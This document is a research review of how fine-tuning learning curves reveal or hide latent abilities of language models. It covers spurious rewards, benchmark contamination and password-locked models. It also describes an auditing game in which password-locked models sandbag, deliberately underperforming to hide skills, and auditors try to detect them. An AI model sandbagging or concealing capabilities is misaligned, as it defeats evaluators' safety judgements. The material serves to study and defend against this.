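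The starting score was also unreliable. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the developer's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has supposedly improved should at least beat the original model given few-shot prompts.

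### Problems the model had seen before

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5's pretraining data had included the test problems. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. They used problems from MATH-500 and from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the models.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
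|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500, correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, correct answer given | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Mathematical skill would not let a model guess the exact wording of half the problems in a test. Even when given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model correctly completed the wording of 39.2% of them. It had clearly memorised many of the questions, and probably solutions too, because it could often answer them without seeing the end.

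Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Each problem combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in a calculation of 1 to 20 steps. They trained models on 700 problems of one length and tested them on another 300 of the same length. The answers often had many decimal places, so the models would almost never have earned the usual reward for an exactly correct answer. Wu and colleagues instead used a reward that increased as the model's answer got closer to the correct one.

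With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the five-step gains to format learning. When they reversed the reward so that wrong answers earned more, performance collapsed.

They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They also ruled out the explanation that Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from any reward, because random rewards should then have helped on the new problems too.

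The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. Besides being new, long random calculations differ from competition problems in requiring a series of precise arithmetic steps and very little insight. A habit that helps with competition problems might therefore not help here, even if the model had memorised nothing.

AIME 2025 makes a closer comparison because its 30 competition problems were written after the models' training data ended. On this test, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the largest of these gains is little more than one problem. This supports Wu and colleagues, though a test of 30 problems could easily miss a modest real gain.

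Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from how they measured the starting score. The original model scored much lower with the developer's chat template, a fixed set of markers around each message, than without it, and they say its pretraining had not included such templates. Training with the template mostly raised the score back to what the original model could already reach without the template.

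An evaluator could have caught the error by testing the model on newly written competition problems and by repeating the training on a model from another family. The partial-problem check takes even less work because it needs no training. If the model can finish the test questions from memory, a jump on that test is poor evidence of anything besides memorization.

### Memory, habit or general readiness?

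Shao et al. and Wu et al. agree that random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. They attribute this to clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, one update can move a token's probability from 50% to no lower than 40% and no higher than 60%.

Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often inside this band, but outside it they push it back towards the band on average. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which no probability can reach, so the only push back towards the band is upward, when the probability falls below 68%. Over many updates, likely tokens therefore become more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, they no longer saw the steady rise, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

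The two papers disagree about what those likely tokens contain. Wu and colleagues argue that the tokens mostly contain remembered answers. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept code reasoning as their example and traced the gains to behaviour learned in pretraining. They also warned that large gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. When trained with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo models got worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen to a few middle layers, and report that turning certain neurons in those layers up or down could strengthen or suppress the gains from contamination.

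These experiments show that something specific to Qwen happens on this test, but part of the method assumes the conclusion. For their internal tests, Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, even if the model got it right because it had started to write code. They also chose Minerva Math as a second contaminated test because its score had shifted so much, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 problems (0.37%) when given the first 60% of each.

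On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated control, the score rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think the model was learning the format or showing latent ability there. So contamination and real elicitation may both have contributed to the original jump, in different proportions on different tests.

Other researchers have found gains from random rewards in models without Qwen's history. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report these gains in the Llama and QwQ families, and calculate that the clipping bias is too weak to teach a model anything. They propose that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training does it less harm and is more likely to improve it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random or otherwise uninformative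 rewards helped a Llama model on two of the tasks tested, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, made the strongest case that a quick jump doesn't require remembered answers. They trained versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development for 500 steps each on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Of the two versions below, one comes from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a stage that adds selected, task-focused data.

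| | End of pretraining | Early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| Average gain from random rewards | 4.3 points | 26.8 points |
| Best run with random rewards on a fixed set of the older version's answers | 9.5% | 80.0% |

In the last row, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the difference must come from the models themselves. This counts against an explanation based only on how many of the answers were correct. The best run overstates the typical gain, though. Over 16 runs, the average gains on those answers were only 0.6 and 4.5 points.

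A single successful run would also have given a poor idea of what the training usually does. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced nearly all of the average gain of 26.8 points. The effect also came and went across twelve versions saved during mid-training. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

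In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One mid-training version of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The training data contained no problems or answers, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. It may have learned to treat a maths instruction as a cue to use what it already knew.

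Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean what further training can get out of a model, and propose measuring it with random rewards, which don't give away answers. They acknowledge that the mechanism could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing words. The test problems were new, so the model could not have memorized their answers, but it may already have trained on similar problems, since the gains appeared only after it had begun training on task-focused data.

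*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. On the evidence so far, contamination probably explains much of the jump on MATH-500, but it can't be the only reason uninformative training raises scores.

### False alarms in a sandbagging audit

Evaluators can also correctly identify a latent ability but misjudge why it was hidden. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were deliberately underperforming.

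Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a much smaller model. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three models were not concealing any ability, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or suddenly switching languages. The last, Yew, was an ordinary small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model with suspiciously weak performance for its size.

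Without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging, but gave Cedar only a 25% chance of sandbagging. The team then tried fine-tuning each model for many epochs on a single correct solution from a stronger model, and kept whichever epoch improved the test score most.

Cedar's scores rose sharply across the tests, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging increased to 96%. The team would probably have caught Oak too if there had been time. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, its score rose by about 35 points. One demonstration restored the full hidden performance of both locked models.

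But innocent models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. A small reference model that the team knew was innocent also gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. Under the rules of the game, a sandbagging model had to underperform by at least 10 points on some test, so a gain of that size couldn't show whether a model was sandbagging. The blue team classified two of the five models correctly.

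The size of a gain was also a poor guide to how much a model had been hiding. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, whereas one demonstration raised it by about 35. If an honest copy of Oak would also have gained the other roughly 22 points from the demonstration, it would have set off the same alarm.

Keeping the best epoch probably made some of the gains look larger than they were. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at every epoch, and the evaluator measures it on 100 questions at each of ten epochs. The standard error of each score is 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would be nearly 8 points too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because scores on the same questions share much of their error. Choosing the epoch on a separate validation set would remove the bias.

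Baobab's 10 points may still have been a real improvement in how well it used its knowledge. If so, the jump did reflect a latent skill, but an evaluator would have been wrong to infer that Baobab had been hiding it. The reference model gained the same 10 points on the reasoning test when it trained on a solved programming task instead of a reasoning problem. A program doesn't show how to solve reasoning puzzles, so training on it probably changed something more general, such as how carefully the model worked or how it set out its answers.

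An evaluator can check for this error by training a control model, known to have no hidden skill, on the same demonstration with the same choice of epoch. The control's gain is an estimate of how much a model with no hidden skill would improve. The ideal control would be the original model before anyone locked it, but the game's rules forbade the blue team from trying to identify the originals, and an evaluator may not have access to one either. Several controls are better than one, because in the first phase models with no hidden skill responded to quite different prompts, which made the reference model a misleading guide to the others.

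For now, the researchers recommend that developers remove any sandbagging by training models on the type of task in the evaluation. This raises the score to a more realistic level without anyone having to decide whether the model was hiding anything.

### When one example gives the test away

In the same audit, the jumps were even larger on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where models had to use software tools to make their moves and win or draw against an optimal player. After training on one successful game, most models succeeded nearly every time, whether or not they had been sandbagging. Taken at face value, these jumps would suggest that the models had known how to play all along.

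A simpler explanation is that the model repeated the moves in the demonstration. The opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed every time by doing this. If it moves first, it chooses among nine free squares, then seven, five, three and one, which allows at most 945 sequences. Picking one takes less than 10 bits of information. The demonstration supplied all of that information, so this was teaching, even though the curve looks like elicitation.

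Testing on held-out games would not have helped, because with this opponent every test game can be the same as the training game. A better test could use an opponent that chooses at random among equally good moves, or start each game with a few squares already filled. A model that had only memorised one sequence would fall back towards its original score, while one that had begun to use a general ability to play would still do well.

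The rules of noughts and crosses were certainly familiar from pretraining, and only the winning sequence may have been new. Mao and colleagues separated old knowledge from new more cleanly by including multiple-choice questions about made-up facts, some of which required combining two facts. With correct rewards, an OLMo-2 version from early in pretraining reached 97.5% on these questions, where guessing would give 25%, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. The model can't have known the made-up facts before, so a high score after training doesn't require prior knowledge of a test's content. However, this took up to 500 training steps, and the result doesn't show how few distinct examples would have been enough.

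An evaluator can measure how quickly a model learns something new by inventing a convention. Suppose a parcel is a "dax" if its weight in kilograms is even and its destination begins with a vowel, and a "wug" otherwise. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on 4, 8 and 16 labelled parcels and tests it on new ones. If the score jumps, the model has learned and applied a rule that can't have been in its pretraining data.

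Repeating this with many invented conventions estimates how often the model produces an early jump on a skill it lacks, which is the hardest figure to obtain for the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 6 out of 20 conventions produce a jump, and that latent skills produce one 80% of the time (both figures are invented). The ratio is then 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a jump raises a 50% prior probability that the skill was latent to 73%. With only 20 conventions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.

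The conventions must resemble the real task in answer length, number of possible answers and complexity of the rule. A two-label rule for parcels is a fair comparison for a task that sorts chemicals into two classes by a simple property. For a test that requires a thousand separate facts about chemicals, the evaluator should instead invent a thousand unrelated facts. The evaluator should then test the model both on facts that were in its training examples and on facts that were left out.

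## When has a slow climb concealed a skill that was already there?

An evaluator who misreads a jump in the learning curve may credit a model with a skill it lacks. Misreading a slow climb is usually worse in a safety test, because someone who takes it as proof that a dangerous skill is absent may approve the release of a model that has it. A latent skill with many parts could climb slowly if its parts surfaced one by one, but slow climbs have also had different causes.

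### Answers one letter long

The clearest case is the multiple-choice task that Greenblatt and colleagues gave their password-locked models. The models had the skill by construction, but most of it appeared only after a few hundred examples. An evaluator who stopped at 64 examples would have seen a model that was still improving, as if it were learning the skill from them.

Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the delay came partly from how little information a single letter carries. Suppose that the unlocked model gives its favourite answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, while the locked model guesses evenly among four options (both figures are invented). The average evidence from one label that the task calls for the better way of answering is

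$$0.6\,\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.25} + 0.4\,\log_2\frac{0.4/3}{0.25} \approx 0.4 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate, 50 labels provide 20 bits, enough to single out a way of responding that started at odds of a million to one against. An ideal learner would therefore need dozens of examples instead of one, but probably not hundreds.

Memorisation, the other cause they suggest, may explain much of the rest. A model can fit 16 questions by storing 16 letters, which take at most 32 bits. Its training loss is then close to zero, so further passes hardly change the model, even if it still answers other questions badly. Storing a whole program word for word is much harder, and training may more easily make the program probable by restoring the model's general ability to write code.

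The training settings may also have contributed to the delay. Greenblatt and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for multiple choice than for the written tasks. Their optimiser, Lion, moves each parameter by a distance that depends almost entirely on the learning rate, so the same number of steps could change the multiple-choice model only about a tenth as much. Larger training sets also allowed more training. With fewer than 256 examples in the set, the model saw at most 1,024 in total, counting repeats, while with 512 it could see 2,048. But they had used the same low learning rate to install the lock, so there may have been less to undo. We can't tell from these results how much of the delay came from the settings.

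An evaluator could make each example more informative by asking for written reasoning before the answer letter, but a model can also learn the skill from a worked explanation.

### Demonstrations from a weaker model

When a skill exceeds what the evaluator can do, good demonstrations may not exist. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning password-locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models' scores rose above Llama-7B's but levelled off below, often far below, what they could achieve with the password. More of the same demonstrations did not close the gap.

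Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills in 2024 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens what anyone can conclude from such a test.

Stopping training early does little to help. It could help if the model answered well for a while before learning to copy the weaker model's mistakes, but Greenblatt and colleagues found such a peak only in maths, and it was small. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations and then rewarding correct answers worked better and often led to high scores. This method requires someone who can recognise a correct answer, which may be easier than writing one.

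Faulty labels can also slow the curve. If yes-or-no labels are right 70% of the time and the errors are random, each label carries about 0.12 bits instead of 1. An ideal learner then needs about eight times as many labels, which moves the curve three doublings to the right. If the errors follow a pattern, as a weak model's errors tend to, more labels may only repeat them, and the model being trained can learn the pattern too.

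Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between reliable labels at an assumed $1 each and cheap ones at 10 cents. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the cheap labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the reliable ones, and found three regimes:

- With up to $64, it was best to buy only cheap labels (the quantity-dominant regime).
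- With $256 to $512, a mixture was best (the mixed regime).
- With $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only reliable labels (the quality-dominant regime).

These boundaries are averages over five tasks. The next table gives the best accuracy at each budget on three of them, which test everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
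|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with two solved examples in every prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |

In the first row, accuracy rises by about 5 points per doubling of the budget at first and about 2.5 points later. The horizontal axis is money, and the mixture of labels changes along it, so this isn't an ordinary learning curve. Still, an evaluator who saw a climb like this would probably think the model was being taught the skill. Mallen and Belrose treat it as elicitation because they assume tasks like these are well represented in pretraining text. That assumption is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that the skill was already there than a password that reveals it.

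Part of the slow climb probably comes from the experiment's design. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama with a new output layer whose parameters were random. Even if the rest of the model already encoded every correct answer, accuracy would have started near 50%, and the model would have needed training to output those answers.

The second row is better evidence of a latent skill than the shape of the first. Two solved examples in the prompt added five points at a budget of $65, and it made little difference whether their labels were reliable. Two examples with possibly wrong labels can't teach a model much about reading comprehension, so they more likely clarified the task.

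Mallen and Belrose also fine-tuned models of different sizes on MMLU. Even 1,024 reliable labels did not dependably bring out the knowledge of Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. But GPT-4o mini kept its original output layer, and its developers may already have trained it on similar questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. If larger models do need fewer examples to show what they know, a small model's skill could look absent after a number of examples that is enough for a large model.

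### Knowledge stored in the wrong place

More examples don't always bring out what a model has stored. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them with the same questions about the other half.

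With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a detail, they predicted the detail's first token more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on questions about some of the people, they could answer those questions, but they correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the rest. No fine-tuning method solved the problem, and neither did larger models or more passes over the biographies.

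| Training text | Correct answers about the other people |
|---|---|
| One biography each | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different wordings, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in the same wording, with the sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different wordings, with the sentences in different orders | 96.6% |
| One biography each, mixed from the start with questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

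The 300,000 training questions covered half of the people, with six questions about each. On an ordinary learning curve, the model in the first row would look as if it had never read the biographies, because its score stayed very low even at the far right.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read details from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time right after the person's name, but nearly always just before the employer appeared. The model had tied the employer to the whole run of sentences before it. With varied biographies, nearly every detail was available as soon as the model had read the name, which is all a question provides. In the single biographies, the birth date always came right after the name and was the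 easiest detail to recover, with 33% of answers correct.

Whether this counts as a latent skill depends on what the evaluator is testing. Greenblatt and colleagues propose testing whether a reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that gives the person's name followed by "was born on" contains no part of the answer, and the model completes it correctly, so it has that fact even though it can't answer a question about it. To get the employer, the prompt would have to include the preceding sentences of the biography, which only someone who already has the biography could supply. I would call that stored knowledge without the skill of answering questions.

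An evaluator should still record it when the subject is dangerous, because someone who has part of a document could use the model to get the rest.

Models trained on ordinary text also store facts they can't readily produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking first.

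When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning adds no outside information, so most of these facts were probably already stored, although a model can sometimes infer an answer instead of remembering it. Calderon and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so their results don't show the shape of the learning curves. But an evaluator can use their completion test to check for stored knowledge when a curve is slow or flat.

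Fine-tuning can sometimes get a model to answer questions about facts it has memorised by rote. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model memorise invented pairs, such as a book and its author, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned it on an ordinary question about just one of 100 pairs. The model answered correctly for all the pairs when the question used the same wording, and 76% of the time when the wording was new.

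Fine-tuning worked better when the model had memorized the pairs more thoroughly. After three passes over the pairs, the model could recall 48% of them, and fine-tuning on 50 pairs gave 35% accuracy with new wordings. After 20 passes, the same fine-tuning gave 98%. A model with a weak memory of a subject may therefore improve little with a training set that would immediately bring out a strong one.

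The contrast with the biographies probably comes from where the models stored the facts. In the rote-learning experiment, each answer came directly after the name and the symbol. General pretraining may also have helped, but Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work that found the same extraction failure in a pretrained Llama-7B, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

A model may be able to recall a fact but fail to use it when a question combines it with another. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on pairs of facts, such as which gene is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two.

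Dai and colleagues then copied the internal numbers that represented the question's subject from one layer of a model to another. This added no information, yet it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 12% to 50%. They used the right answers to choose where to put the numbers, so 50% is an upper limit. A training method that used one fixed pair of layers, and didn't need the right answers at test time, still nearly doubled the chaining score on Qwen2.5. Dai and colleagues propose that once a model has memorised a fact, the training loss on that fact becomes too small to drive the changes that would make it usable. The same could be true of the one-letter answers.

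Sometimes a model that fails to combine facts has no latent skill for doing so. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used varied biographies, so its models answered questions about single facts almost perfectly after fine-tuning. Their accuracy on questions with two or three steps stayed at chance. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy to only 8%, and did not raise it at all for people whose facts had never been combined in the pretraining data. The models had the facts available but seem to have lacked the ability to combine them.

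### The same examples in a different code

The way a demonstration presents an answer can also affect how much of a skill the model shows. In an informal 2024 experiment, GPT-4o mini had to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. It can do this when asked, but the prompt was only to evaluate the text, so it failed until it learned from fine-tuning what kind of evaluation to give.

Each training set contained the same 256 tweets but used one of four labeling schemes. Two schemes were natural, using "Positive" and "Negative" or 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The other two reversed the digits or used "Horizontal" for positive and "Vertical" for negative. With every scheme, the model learned to classify new tweets, and could also do so when the prompt and tweets were in French.

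When a new instruction told the model to give the opposite of its evaluation, only models trained with the natural codes ever did so without further training. The tweets and judgements were the same in all four cases. An evaluator who used only an arbitrary code could therefore have concluded that the model couldn't adapt its judgements to a new instruction, even though the same number of examples with a natural code would have shown that it could.

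The experiment was small, with three runs per code, and it didn't vary the number of examples. The experimenter had also hoped to find a published evaluation whose result would be overturned by better formatting, but didn't find one. When a model learns slowly, it would still be sensible to repeat the training with a more natural answer format before treating the skill as absent, and to test the model on variations of the task as well as on new examples of the same kind.

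### When the training fails

A curve can also stay low because the training isn't working. This was a familiar problem with BERT, an early language model whose results varied widely when researchers fine-tuned it on the same data with different random seeds. Many blamed small training sets. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested that explanation by training on 1,000 examples from each of three language tasks, with 25 seeds per task.

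With three passes over the 1,000 examples, many runs ended no better than always choosing the most common answer. When Mosbach and colleagues trained for as many steps as they would have used on the full dataset, only one run across all three tasks failed. Scores were still lower than with the full datasets, but the failures had come mainly from too few steps.

They also found that a common version of the training method left out a correction that makes early updates smaller. Without it, updates are roughly three to seven times as large during the first 100 steps. Restoring the correction made training more stable, as did training for longer with a lower learning rate.

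Failed runs can make the average learning curve look as if fine-tuning taught the skill gradually. In a hypothetical case, successful runs score 80% and failed runs score 50%, regardless of the number of examples. If 8 in 10 runs fail with 16 examples, 6 with 64, 4 with 256, 2 with 1,024 and none with 4,096, the average rises from 56% to 80%, a steady 3 points per doubling of the examples, even though the successful runs already had the full skill with 16 examples.

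A learning rate that is too low can delay the rise in every run. If the number of passes is fixed and progress depends roughly on the learning rate times the number of steps, a rate ten times too low means the rise takes about ten times as many examples (about 3.3 doublings). A skill that would have surfaced with 50 examples then appears to need 500.

Evaluators can make a mistake of this size when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA adapters. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and people often keep the old rate by mistake. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters placed only on the attention layers do worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

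The best learning rate can also depend on the adapter's rank, which determines its size. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the best rate for one maths dataset with a standard optimiser fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. Thinking Machines found that the best rate hardly changes with rank if the adapter's output is divided by the rank. The two results are compatible because the Muon experiments increased another multiplier in proportion to the rank, which cancels that division. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives rules for predicting how the best rate changes under different setups.

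*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten versions of LoRA and found that they reached similar peak scores once each had a suitable learning rate. One version needed a rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. At a single shared rate, some versions could therefore have seemed much worse at bringing out a skill.

The training loss helps distinguish a failed run from an absent skill. In the failed BERT runs, it stayed near 0.69, or −ln(1/2), the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers. A model that lacks a skill can usually still memorise its training examples, so its training loss falls while its test score stays low. The same pattern occurs when a model has stored knowledge that it can't extract, as with the biographies, so a falling training loss rules out a failed run but doesn't show that the skill was absent.

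If the training loss stays high, the evaluator should try more steps, several learning rates and more seeds before concluding anything about the skill. But a falling training loss doesn't prove the settings are good, since a model can memorise one-letter answers under settings that elicit little else.

A positive control tests the whole procedure. The evaluator takes a skill the model is known to have, hides it behind a password, and tries to unlock it with the same answer length, label quality and training settings used for the skill under test. If the known skill also takes hundreds of examples to surface, a slow climb on the skill under test is little evidence that the model lacks that skill. If the known skill surfaces after eight examples, the settings are probably adequate, but the model could still have knowledge that is harder to elicit than any password-locked skill.
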